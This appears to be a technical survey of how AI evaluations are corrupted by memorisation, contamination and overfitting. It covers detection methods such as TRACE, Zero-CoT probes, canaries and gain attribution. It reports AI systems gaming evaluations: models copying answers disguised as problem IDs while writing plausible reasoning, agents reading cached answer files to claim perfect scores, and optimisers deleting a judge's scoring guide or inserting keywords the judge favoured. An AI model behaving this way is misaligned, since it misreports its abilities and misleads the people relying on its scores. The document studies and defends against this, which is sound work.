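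They gave each model the opening line of a function from its training data, together with some of the code before it, and let the model write the rest. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, then made up ten inputs, ran the original and the model's version on each, and compared the results, including errors and changes to files. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

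- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their textual similarity was below 0.75 on BLEU, a score based on shared runs of up to four words.
- An earlier version of the model, from before it trained on that data, did not reproduce the behaviour.

The last condition removes functions that any competent model would write from the opening line. One function that met all three conditions contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model reproduced the same values in completely restructured code, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, while the earlier model wrote unrelated logic.

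Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions were functionally memorised. For OLMo-3-32B, the largest model, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that running the code had flagged, and 66.9% of its own flags were for code that looked alike but behaved differently. The earlier model is an imperfect control because the later one had also trained on much other data and may simply have become better at programming.

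Running the code takes two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues checked how well faster methods predict the result. In their set of Python functions, 1.97% were true matches, and they set each method to wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Text measures found 26% to 29% of the matches. The best language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68%, though with other prompts the same model found as few as 37%. Embeddings and measures of code structure, such as syntax tree comparison, also did worse than the best judge.

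In 5,000 functions with that share of matches, the best judge would find 67 of the roughly 98 matches and raise 49 false alarms, so 58% of its flags would be right. That is good enough to choose which functions to run, but not for a final verdict. The judge probably did worse than Yang and colleagues' decontaminator because its task was harder. The two functions in each pair started from the same opening line, so even the non-matches were attempts at the same function.

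### Traces in the finished model

A detector without access to the training data has to look for signs that the model has memorized test questions, such as assigning them unusually high probability or completing them from the first part. Both signs depend heavily on the original wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers had disclosed training it on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. Given the first 40% of a MATH question and 16 attempts, the model reached the correct answer for 38.6% of the original questions but only 19.1% of the paraphrased ones. A probability-based detector scored the original MATH questions at 0.730 and the paraphrases at 0.191. Both scores are below its contamination threshold of 0.85, so it would have missed even the originals.

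Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, cause a further problem. Developers typically train them first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs of contamination from the first stage survive the second. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary data and worked solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks, mainly in maths and science. They then tested whether ten detectors could distinguish that half from the unseen half.

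The contaminated model scored 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model trained only on the ordinary data. Several detectors worked at this stage, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random trained-on question above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector, LiRA, reached 89%. It compares the model with a reference model and assumes access to the distribution of the training data. Three simpler detectors, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to its own responses, averaged 73%.

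Then the researchers applied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, using only clean questions. LiRA fell to 80% and the three simpler detectors fell to an average of 58%. After a longer run of 156 steps, the simpler detectors were close to guessing. The model retained what it had learned from the test questions. After the shorter run, it still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

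Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence to a part of the algorithm called clipping. Most of the detectors rely on a gap in the model's confidence,

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unseen}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained-on}}[\ell],$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of a correct response, a number that falls as the model becomes more confident. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares how likely the current model is to write each token with how likely the version that produced the response was. If the ratio moves too far from 1, clipping discards that token's contribution to the update. Correct responses to unseen questions vary more, so clipping removes more of the unusual ones and leaves typical responses to drive the training. Confidence on unseen questions then rises faster, and $G$ shrinks.

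The mathematical argument covers a simplified setting, but an experiment supports it. GRPO lowered the AUROC of one detector by 14.2 points with clipping and by 2.2 without it. A second algorithm gave a similar result. Since many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, ordinary training could remove these traces even if no one intends to hide them.

Contamination at the end of training was harder still to detect. The researchers took four finished reasoning models and trained them on worked solutions to half of each benchmark. Average scores rose by between 3 and 12 points, yet no detector averaged above 66% AUROC on any of the models, and most were close to 50%. The models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half as on the half they were trained on. Part of the gain may therefore be learning that carries over to similar questions, which would not be overfitting. Confidence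 alone can't show whether this happened, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Another kind of test checks whether the model needs its reasoning. If it still answers a hard question correctly after someone cuts the reasoning short, it probably did not get the answer by reasoning. Lan and colleagues use this idea in their Zero-CoT Probe, which removes the chain of thought altogether. With an open model, the tester begins the response with words that introduce the final answer, so the model has to give the answer immediately. With a closed model, the tester can only instruct it to reply with the answer alone, which Lan and colleagues expect to become less effective as companies train models to reason step by step.

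Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing out the steps, so the probe also needs a comparison. For each question, the researchers produce a reference version with the same logic but different numbers and wording. In one original problem, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the answer is 160 pages per book. A paraphrase keeps these numbers but changes the name and calls the books "tomes". The reference version has five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model that has memorised the answer 160 may still produce it for the paraphrase, but memorising it won't help with the reference version.

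The probe then tests whether the model does better on the original questions than on the reference set. It converts the p-value of that test into a "Contamination Confidence" score. For $p$ below about 0.37, the two steps are

$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}, \qquad C = \frac{B}{B+1}.$$

For larger $p$, $B$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.5, which means no evidence of contamination. A p-value of 0.05 gives $C = 0.71$, and 0.001 gives 0.98. Because $B$ is an upper bound on how strongly the data can favour contamination, $C$ is the highest probability of contamination the result can support, assuming even odds beforehand. An auditor should not report it as the probability that the model is contaminated.

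Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math answered 49.3% of the original MATH questions, 43.1% of the paraphrases and 31.3% of the reference versions. The confidence score was close to 1 for both the originals and the paraphrases. Lan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on six paraphrases of each question in half of Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark, then trained it with GRPO. The probe again gave scores close to 1 for that half, and between 0.55 and 0.64 for the unseen half. So the probe can work after the kind of training that weakened the older detectors, although the two papers used different models and data. The probe needs a reference set, and the method for producing one works only on questions with numbers to change.

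*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) had already used truncated reasoning to detect reward hacking. It studied models that exploit a flaw in their training without mentioning it in their reasoning. In one set-up, the prompt for each maths problem contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The trained model learned to copy the ID while writing what looked like an ordinary solution. A reviewer that reads the solution can find little evidence of the copying, except an occasional mistake in the logic just before the right answer.

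Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer at each one. In maths, the researchers sample five answers per cut and average the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve,

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[\hat R \mid \text{first fraction } t \text{ of the reasoning}]\,dt,$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward used in training, including its flaws. A model that earns the full reward at every cut scores 1, and one that earns it only with the complete reasoning scores close to 0. A response counts as a hack if it scores above the average of the same model before reinforcement learning.

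To label the real hacks, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. They compared TRACE with language-model reviewers that read the full reasoning, using Qwen2.5-72B for maths and the 32B version for code. When a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in maths, while the reviewer levelled off near 0.7. In code, the scores were 0.6 and less than 0.1. The reviewer did especially badly when the model exploited a second flaw, which was that the scoring accepted any negative number. The model reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer, but TRACE found negative answers even at the earliest points where it cut off the reasoning.

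These reviewers are far weaker than current models, so the size of the gap is out of date. A stronger reviewer may still have difficulty, because it would also be reading a plausible solution that does not explain the answer. TRACE can't assess a model that skips its reasoning entirely, as the smallest model did in one of the coding experiments. It also has no reference questions, so it could mistake a model that has learned to solve problems with less writing for one that cheats. Wang and colleagues report that the score stayed flat in models trained without a flaw to exploit, but longer training might change that. An early answer also doesn't show whether the model memorised it from the training data or copied it from the prompt.

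### Sensitivity to wording as a rival explanation

Some simpler audits treat any drop in score on paraphrased questions as evidence of memorisation. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and paraphrases of them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases, which they attribute to reliance on familiar wording. But the accuracy of GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, a difference of about nine questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Such a low score from a capable model suggests a fault in how the test recorded its answers.

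A model may also lose points on a paraphrase because its answers depend on the question's wording, whether or not it has seen the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 13 models on four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The models then answered without random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

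Overall accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but many changes on individual questions cancelled out. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy whether the researchers scored its answers to the original questions or its most frequent answers across the paraphrases. But the two scoring methods gave different results on 23% of the questions. Models often got the original question wrong and a paraphrase right, which memorising the original cannot explain. Faghih and colleagues conclude that apparent signs of contamination may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

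Their data leave some room for the other explanation. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, whereas purely random effects of wording should have helped some models and hurt others. Memorisation could cause the drop, but so could faulty paraphrases. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks on only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, so up to 7.6% of the paraphrases may have differed slightly in meaning from the originals. That is enough to account for much of the drop. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, accuracy by majority vote rose for eight of 15 models and fell for seven. This points towards faulty paraphrases, although a majority vote can also raise accuracy and hide a small loss.

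Lan and colleagues' design handles the objection better because it changes the wording and the numbers separately. Qwen2.5-Math scored six points lower on the paraphrases than on the original MATH questions, which could be due to wording. It scored another twelve points lower on the reference versions, and wording is a harder explanation for that drop because both sets have new wording and mainly the numbers differ. The reference questions were also no harder when the model could reason in full. As a control, the researchers ran the probe on GSM1K, a benchmark published after the model's training data ended. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 23.3% of the original questions and 22.2% of the reference versions, so new wording and numbers made almost no difference when it could not have seen the questions before.

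## Answers hidden in learned prompts, skills and rules

An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by editing text that it reads before each task. The text may be a prompt, a list of rules, or a skill, which is a file of instructions for one kind of work. A reviewer can read anything memorised this way, but recognising it is difficult because an answer can take many forms and developers give their reviewers different instructions about which forms to reject.

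### How the text changes

In the basic loop, the agent fails a task, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes a rule, and the agent tries again with that rule. The rule is kept if the score rises.

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) applies this loop to skills. After a failed run, a model identifies what went wrong and which parts of the skill worked, then edits the skill and runs the agent on the same task again. The method does this up to three times and keeps the best version. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 36.1% of tasks without a skill, 39.5% with a skill written in one go, and 61.6% after up to three revisions.

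The 61.6% comes from the same tasks whose test results guided the revisions, so a skill that contained the answer would score as well as one that taught the model how to do the task. The loop also stops at the first success, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The paper reports that the revised skills also help other models and work in other task environments. Only the transfer to other environments is evidence against memorised answers, since another model could read an answer in the skill just as easily.

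*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter loop. A small open model, Gemma 4 12B, serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and also writes rules based on its failed conversations. After each batch of up to four edits, the system runs the old and new rules six times each on about 16 tasks the agent had failed and 16 it had always solved. The edits stay if the new rules bring at least four more successes. The full set of rules must then beat the previous set on 200 validation tasks.

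Neither test removes every useless rule. In the researchers' simulations, the first test keeps 31% of batches that have no effect, and a rule set with no real effect passes validation 75% of the time if it gets a second attempt. A rule that fits only one training task can therefore remain alongside good ones if it does no harm.

Still, the rules cannot consist mainly of memorised answers. On the benchmark's official tasks, which the loop never used, the rules alone raised the success rate from 72.6% to 77.4% for the shop and from 56.0% to 68.5% for the airline. Most of the airline gain made up for a loss from the researchers splitting the airline's policy into separate files, since an agent with the whole policy in its prompt scored 67.5%.

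Other loops have even less protection against bad rules. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, tested several learning methods on tasks with misleading material or faulty records. One method, ACE, adds every rule the model proposes to a playbook, so the only filter is a validation test of the whole playbook. In one spreadsheet experiment, the model wrote 22 rules, three of which carried over the distracting material. The playbook passed validation, and all 22 rules went into use. In another experiment, the researchers attached the result of a failed attempt to the record of a different attempt. The model invented a cause for the supposed failure and used it to justify two new rules.

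### One answer in three forms

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a furniture shop. A customer returns a reading lamp with a dent in the base, twelve days after buying it for $80. The shop deducts 20% for damage, so the correct refund is $64, but the agent refunds the full $80 and fails the task. The model that writes the rules can see the expected refund, and any of these additions would fix the failure:

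- A value: "For order 5518, refund $64."
- A paraphrase: "The customer with the dented reading lamp gets back four fifths of what she paid."
- A narrow rule: "If a customer returns a damaged lamp twelve days after buying it, deduct 20%."
- A general rule: "Deduct 20% from the refund for any damaged item."

All four raise the score by the same amount. If the next customer returns a $150 chair with a cracked leg, only the general rule leads to the correct refund of $120. The narrow rule is the hardest to reject because it agrees with the shop's policy and contains neither the order number nor the answer. In practice, though, only the lamp task triggers it.

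### What reviewers are told to reject

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* uses a leakage judge to check the maths hints that a small model writes for a larger one. The judge counts only the final answer or an equivalent value as a leak, which is one of the narrowest definitions. It would reject the $64 refund and pass the narrow rule as a method. It would probably also pass "four fifths of what she paid", because that is only a partial setup until someone looks up the price.

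The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the 1,000 problems had at least one flagged hint. The paper reports no check of these verdicts against human labels. The researchers used a language model as the judge instead of an exact text search because a short answer, such as 2, can easily appear in a hint by coincidence.

Other results in the paper support its conclusion that leaked answers do not explain the gains. With the trained hints, the share of problems that the larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 19.0% to 39.2%. Even if every flagged problem was solved only because of a leak, leaks would account for only 3 of the 20 points. A model that found the answer in its hint would also usually get the problem right, yet only 2.2% of individual attempts succeeded. But neither argument rules out hints that give most of the solution without the final value. In the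 paper's examples, training made the hints more specific, and they often gave the exact substitution or construction to use. This is a fault if the aim is to measure how well the larger model reasons by itself, but not if the aim is to solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues use both code and a language model to check new rules. The code blocks any rule that names a database key or an amount that does not appear in the company's policy. In the refund example, it would block a rule containing the order number or the $64, but not the paraphrase or the narrow rule, which contain neither. The prompts for writing and reviewing rules also forbid task-specific identifiers and amounts.

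The language model's self-review looks instead for a conversation with another customer in which following the rule would break the policy in one of seven ways, such as making a choice that belongs to the customer. The system blocks the rule only if two independent reviews both find such a conversation. Of 220 edits, self-review blocked 30 and the code checks blocked 10. The code checks also cover faults unrelated to memorisation, such as quoting evidence that is not in the record, so it is unclear how many of those 10 were blocked for memorised details.

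For 21 of the 30 edits that self-review blocked, at least one review found that the rule would forbid something the policy allows. Self-review therefore mainly tests for rules that are too broad. The narrow lamp rule would pass because it gives the right refund whenever it applies. Making a rule narrower is an easy way to get it approved. Zhang and colleagues estimate error rates for their retest and validation steps but give none for self-review.

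*SKILLREVISE* has a much broader definition. Its filters remove task-specific constants, output paths, hidden answers and shortcuts that exploit the verifier from the general repair principles that the system can add to a shared memory after an evaluation. The paper sets out the leakage boundary for the skills themselves separately. "Hidden answers" could cover all three forms in the refund example, but the filters would still have to detect them.

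Yu and colleagues use a model to review the distracting text that they add to the tasks, and humans audit samples. The text must not change the task's goal or supply a second correct answer. The rules that ACE learned went through no comparable review.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the definition closest to this report's idea of overfitting. The paper describes months of automatic prompt revision in production, mostly for legal and commercial documents. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes edits to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the edits. The Teacher rejects text that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case or includes an identifier found in only one case. It also checks whether a rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced, and whether the reason for the rule comes from the field of work or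 from the test set.

That question covers all three forms, but a reviewer may not be able to answer it from the text of a rule alone. In Wahi's example, a limit on the length of a contract is fair if it comes from a professional standard, but overfitted if the model inferred it from three failing cases that happened to exceed it, even if the wording is identical. A reviewer would need to know where the rule came from. Zhang and colleagues' system keeps some of this information by requiring the model to quote its evidence word for word from the record of the failed conversation.

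The table applies each definition to the invented rules. The entries are inferred from the definitions and are not test results.

| Reviewer | Value: "refund $64" | Paraphrase: "four fifths of what she paid" | Narrow rule: "damaged lamp, twelve days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage judge in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | Reject | Probably pass | Pass |
| Code checks of Zhang and colleagues | Reject | Pass | Pass |
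| Self-review of Zhang and colleagues, by its seven grounds | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Memory filters in *SKILLREVISE* | Reject | Reject if recognised | Reject if recognised |
| Teacher of Wahi | Reject | Reject if recognised | Reject if recognised |

### Perfect scores from cached answers

Wahi does not trust the Teacher to make the final decision. He lists eleven ways evaluation failed, in four classes: bias in the judge, faults in the metric or the surrounding code, wrong reference answers, and reward hacking.

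In one case of judge bias, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. In a second case, a fault in the surrounding code let an optimiser improve its score by deleting the judge's entire scoring guide. The judge then returned no usable ratings, and the code filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the empty prompt. In a third case, a data-processing bug marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant, and the optimiser responded by removing the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt.

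In the clearest case of reward hacking, agents in early experiments copied cached answers. Their workspace still held the results of previous evaluations, so they opened those files and returned the expected text. On a set of 47 contract cases, they reported a perfect score. Without file access or cached results, the same skill passed 32 cases (68.1%). Across six sets of cases, agents that read the answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

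One of the 47 cases had a wrong expected answer, which exposed the cheating. The answer called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal violation, a conclusion no one would reach by honest analysis, so an agent that passed the case must have seen the answer. Wahi now deliberately plants such impossible cases, which he calls canaries, and a perfect score triggers an audit.

Another optimiser raised its score without access to any answers. It found that the judge favoured explanations containing certain keywords, so it added an instruction for the agent to include them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

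### The argument for fixed checks

Wahi concludes that a language model should advise and fixed checks should make the final decision, because an optimiser cannot persuade fixed checks. Four checks run in code before the Teacher reads an edit. Two limit how many instructions the edit can change and how many examples it can add, one looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and one confirms that the prompt still works and keeps its output format. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. If an edit passes both stages, the system reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the score has dropped.

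Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of changes to the scoring guide did not increase the judge's exact agreement with reference scores for 54 code directories. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi takes this as evidence that constraints on a judge work better than advice. But the increase was only five directories in a single run. Human experts provided the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match those experts provided the rest.

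The rejections are stronger evidence against relying on the Teacher alone. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of revision. In six of them, the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher could not tell from the text how an edit would affect the agent.

The other seven cases are weaker evidence for fixed checks. Three involved instructions to use tools, and one was a canary that an agent passed by reading cached answers. Two were edits with too many examples, but the optimiser had followed a looser limit in its own instructions. The last was the deleted scoring guide, which, according to Wahi, only a human auditor caught. The optimiser did not write a memorised answer into a prompt in any of the 13 cases.

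### What fixed checks cannot see

None of the four code checks compares an edit with the test cases. Wahi leaves the search for copied text to the Teacher, although code could more reliably find ten consecutive words shared with the task. Even a perfect search would miss the paraphrase and the narrow rule about the lamp, because neither needs to share that many consecutive words. A longer list of forbidden phrases would have the same limitation. Wahi acknowledges that fixed checks catch only what the people who wrote them thought of, and keeps the Teacher for decisions about memorisation.

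Rerunning the training cases doesn't reveal a memorised answer, since the answer raises the score on them. Held-out cases can reveal it if there are enough of them. Wahi's largest set has 19 held-out cases, and the score on these rose by 10.5 points, close to the 11.1 points on the training cases. Most of the other held-out sets have four to eight cases, and sets with fewer than 20 cases in total have no held-out cases.

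The keyword trick would probably succeed even with a large held-out set. If the same judge scores the held-out cases, it will reward the same keywords there. Wahi suggests that held-out cases can reveal gross examples of this problem, but this would require a different judge or human labels. For tasks with free-form answers, a language model also produces the final score, so the supposedly fixed decision to keep an edit still depends on a judge.

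Canaries, test cases with absurd expected answers, are the only check in Wahi's system that does not depend on wording. He uses them to catch agents that read answer files, but they could also expose memorised rules. If the optimiser learns from a canary and the revised prompt then passes it, the prompt probably contains the answer as a value, a paraphrase or a narrow rule. This would catch an optimiser that writes a rule for every failure, but could miss one that memorises only a few cases other than the canaries.

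Developers don't need to choose between these methods to save tokens. In one run with 100 cases, the models that diagnosed failures, wrote edits and reviewed them used about 15,000 tokens in total, while running the test cases used about 45 million. Adding a second reviewer, or giving a reviewer access to more of the record, would therefore increase total token use very little.

### Comparing the forms side by side

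Wahi does not report the Teacher's recall, either overall or for each form of answer. A direct test would put the same answer into three copies of a prompt, as a value in one, a paraphrase in another and a narrow rule in the third. A fourth copy would contain the general rule instead, to measure false alarms. Repeating this for many tasks would show how much recall depends on the answer's form.

The closest comparison so far comes from training data. Language models recognised reworded test items more reliably than functions that behaved alike but shared little text. This suggests that paraphrases are easier to detect than answers encoded in a program's logic, although the two tests also differed in difficulty for other reasons.

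## Agent harnesses that encode the structure of a benchmark

A model may not follow the prompts, rules and skill files in a harness, but the rest of the harness is code, which takes effect every time it runs. The code's branches, lookup tables and thresholds can reflect the structure of a benchmark without containing any test answers, so a reviewer that searches for stored answers may find nothing wrong.

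Harness evolution produces such code automatically. One model, the executor, attempts a set of tasks with the current harness. A second model, the proposer, reads the scores and the records of the attempts, then writes new versions. The system runs every version on the same tasks, called the search set, and repeats the cycle for a fixed number of rounds. It then keeps the version $\hat H$ with the highest score $S$:

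$$\hat H = \arg\max_H S(H).$$

The executor's weights stay the same throughout. The proposer can be the same model or a much stronger one.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Amazon and New York University, describes a procedure for finding the source of such a gain. The procedure first tests whether the gain from the original harness $H_0$ to the winner $\hat H$ could be due to chance, and stops if it could. Otherwise, it builds two more harnesses for comparison.

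The first is the original harness with as much computation as the winner uses. If the winner calls the executor ten times per task, the original might run ten times on each task and pick the answer by majority vote. This version is $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, and its lead over $H_0$ is the gain from extra attempts alone.

The second is the winner with its overfitting removed. An analysis agent, itself a language model, reads the code, the prompts and the available records of runs. It looks for direct shortcuts, such as constant answers and lookup tables, and for rules that depend on how the benchmark's makers built the tasks. It disables each one with the smallest possible edit and leaves the rest of the harness alone. The result is $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$, and the three parts of the gain are

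$$\begin{aligned}
T &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0) &&\text{(extra computation)}\\
O &= S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) &&\text{(overfitting)}\\
G &= S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) &&\text{(remainder)}.
\end{aligned}$$

$O$ and $G$ add up to the total gain, $S(\hat H) - S(H_0)$. The researchers treat $O$ as a lower bound on overfitting, since the agent may miss some, and $G$ as an upper bound on the improvement that generalises.

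One of their harnesses contains all three parts. The Meta-Harness framework, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, evolved it for the small open model Qwen3-4B on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The success rate rose by 27.1 percentage points, or 13 tasks. One addition reports when an edit command has not changed any file. Another warns the model if its patch adds at least 12 lines, deletes at least 8, or is too repetitive. The proposer inferred these limits from successful and failed attempts on the search set. The new harness makes 1.44 times as many model calls as the original.

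The published percentages correspond to whole tasks:

- **Extra computation:** The original harness's score counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. A third attempt, which roughly matches the extra calls, solved 3 more tasks, so $T$ is 3/13 of the gain, or 23%.
- **Overfitting:** Without the patch-size warning, the new harness solved 3 fewer tasks, so $O$ is also 23%.
- **Remainder:** The other 7 tasks make up 54%. The researchers credit these to mechanisms such as the message about failed edits.

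The researchers had kept only tasks that take up to an hour to resolve, which probably made short fixes more common than in ordinary software work. The patch-size warning may therefore reflect this selection, even though it contains no answer and sounds like sensible advice.

### What the attribution relies on

A model decides what counts as overfitting, and ablation measures how much each such component contributed by removing it. A person reviews the agent's evidence, its edits, and the method for matching computation. The paper reports no test of the audit's accuracy, such as planting known shortcuts to see how many the agent finds, or measuring how often it flags a fair rule.

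Ablation only partly checks the agent's judgement. Removing a suspicious rule shows whether it affects the score, but a drop doesn't prove that the rule was overfitted, because removing a good rule lowers the score too. $O$ is therefore a lower bound only if all the rules the agent removed were overfitted and removing them did not damage other parts of the harness.

The procedure also has no term for luck. If a harness wins by luck on the search set, it contains no suspicious code, so the procedure counts the lucky gain in the remainder. The initial significance test compares the original only with the winner, so it does not correct for the number of candidates. The procedure assigned the gains of two other SWE-bench harnesses, 4 and 6 tasks, entirely to the remainder. Luck may explain these gains, since both harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

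### Where the gains came from

The researchers applied the procedure to 25 settings, each a combination of framework, executor and benchmark. Besides Meta-Harness, they used SkillOpt, which edits only a skill file, and AHE, in which Opus 4.8 improved its own harness, including its prompts, tools and memory. Of the 25 settings, 21 had a significant gain. Averaging the published percentages for each benchmark gives this table:

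| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative association) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The 89% average for overfitting applies only to ALFWorld. Across all 21 settings, overfitting explains an average of 54% of the gain. Both averages depend on how the researchers handle overlap. If overfitting and extra computation together explain more than the whole gain, the researchers count overfitting's share in full and attribute only the remainder to computation.

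On CREATE, which rewards a large and varied set of answers, the proposers mostly found ways to generate more answers. One evolved harness made 20 model calls per question. Giving the original harness the same computation recovered 49% of the evolved harness's gain, and with another executor it beat the evolved harness.

LiveMath contains a flaw that all three frameworks found. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and this option is the right answer in all 21. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for this wording and selects the option without calling the model. SkillOpt made this option the default choice in its skill file, and AHE added an instruction about it to the system prompt.

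The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is again always correct. With the Meta-Harness version, a 0.8-billion-parameter model answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71 questions. A reader who saw only the total of 75 out of 124 would conclude that the harness had made a tiny model fairly good at advanced mathematics.

### Hard-coded recipes that pass held-out tests

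The ALFWorld harness with no language model, mentioned earlier, began as a 66-line program for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same small executor as in the LiveMath result. After evolution, it had 503 lines and never called the executor. It extracts the object and the destination from the instructions using fixed patterns, then looks up the object in a table of likely locations for 47 objects. Other rules send anything that needs heating to the microwave and anything that needs cleaning to the sink. Its score on the 50 search games rose from 0 to 100%.

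The researchers had made the held-out test harder than usual. The search games covered three types of task (moving, cleaning and heating objects) in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Of the 120 held-out games, 95 involved a new type of task or a new room. The harness solved 112 of the 120 games (93.3%), so it must have solved at least 87 of those 95.

The researchers' explanation is that the proposer, Opus 4.8, already knew the well-known ALFWorld benchmark and wrote this knowledge into the harness. They call this distillation from a stronger proposer. The code supports this explanation, because it has a rule for cooling objects in the fridge although no search game required cooling. The proposer could also have guessed the rule from the actions the simulator offers. Either way, withholding the cooling tasks did not keep the solution out of the harness.

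The ALFWorld harness for Qwen3.6-35B transferred less well. It also reached 100% on the search games, but did worse than the original harness on the held-out games.

Selecting harnesses by their score on separate validation tasks improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness settings and lowered it in the other 6. This selection method cannot remove a shortcut like the one in LiveMath, because the validation questions contain the same shortcut.

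### Changing the benchmark around the tasks

If every task in a benchmark contains the same shortcut, a tester can try to remove it. Zhu and colleagues, who described the OfficeQA shortcut of looking for units just above a table, use a second model to search for changes that remove such shortcuts. In their method, CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution), a proposer edits the harness and a challenger edits how the benchmark presents its tasks, for example by changing file names, document layout or the order of search results. The questions, answers and scoring stay the same.

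A change may make the tasks harder for any harness, so CHASE measures how much of the gain over the original harness disappears. If $R_{\text{rel}}$ is the score on the released benchmark and $R_b$ the score on altered benchmark $b$, the loss of gain is

$$\Delta_b(H) = \big[R_{\text{rel}}(H) - R_{\text{rel}}(H_0)\big] - \big[R_b(H) - R_b(H_0)\big].$$

Suppose the original harness scores 60 and the new one scores 70, but on an altered benchmark they score 55 and 57. The gain falls from 10 points to 2, a loss of 8.

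On OfficeQA, each of the three rounds went as follows:

1. The proposer writes three candidate harnesses. CHASE compares them with the current harness and the original on 49 questions. It chooses the highest scorer among those that lose at most 5 points of gain on every altered benchmark in its archive, which starts out with none.
2. The challenger proposes eight changes designed to destroy the chosen harness's gain. Code rejects invalid changes and duplicates. CHASE runs two of the others on another 49 questions and keeps the one that causes the larger loss.
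3. CHASE runs that change five times on each of 24 fresh questions. If the loss is at least 7.5 points, the altered benchmark joins the archive and constrains all later rounds.

The fresh questions are necessary because the challenger might also find a change that looks damaging only by chance. After the last round, CHASE chooses a final harness that satisfies every constraint and tests it on 76 previously unused questions.

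To be valid, a change must pass seven checks that run in code. The question and answer must stay the same, the documents must contain the same information, and the agent must have the same tools and limits. The scorer must give the same verdicts on a fixed set of right and wrong outputs. The change may alter only what the challenger declared, must not depend on particular questions or answers, and must be repeatable, with a way to undo any reversible part. The challenger's assurance that a change is harmless does not count. People still decide which parts of the benchmark a change may alter, so the checks can't determine whether the harness should have been able to rely on those parts.

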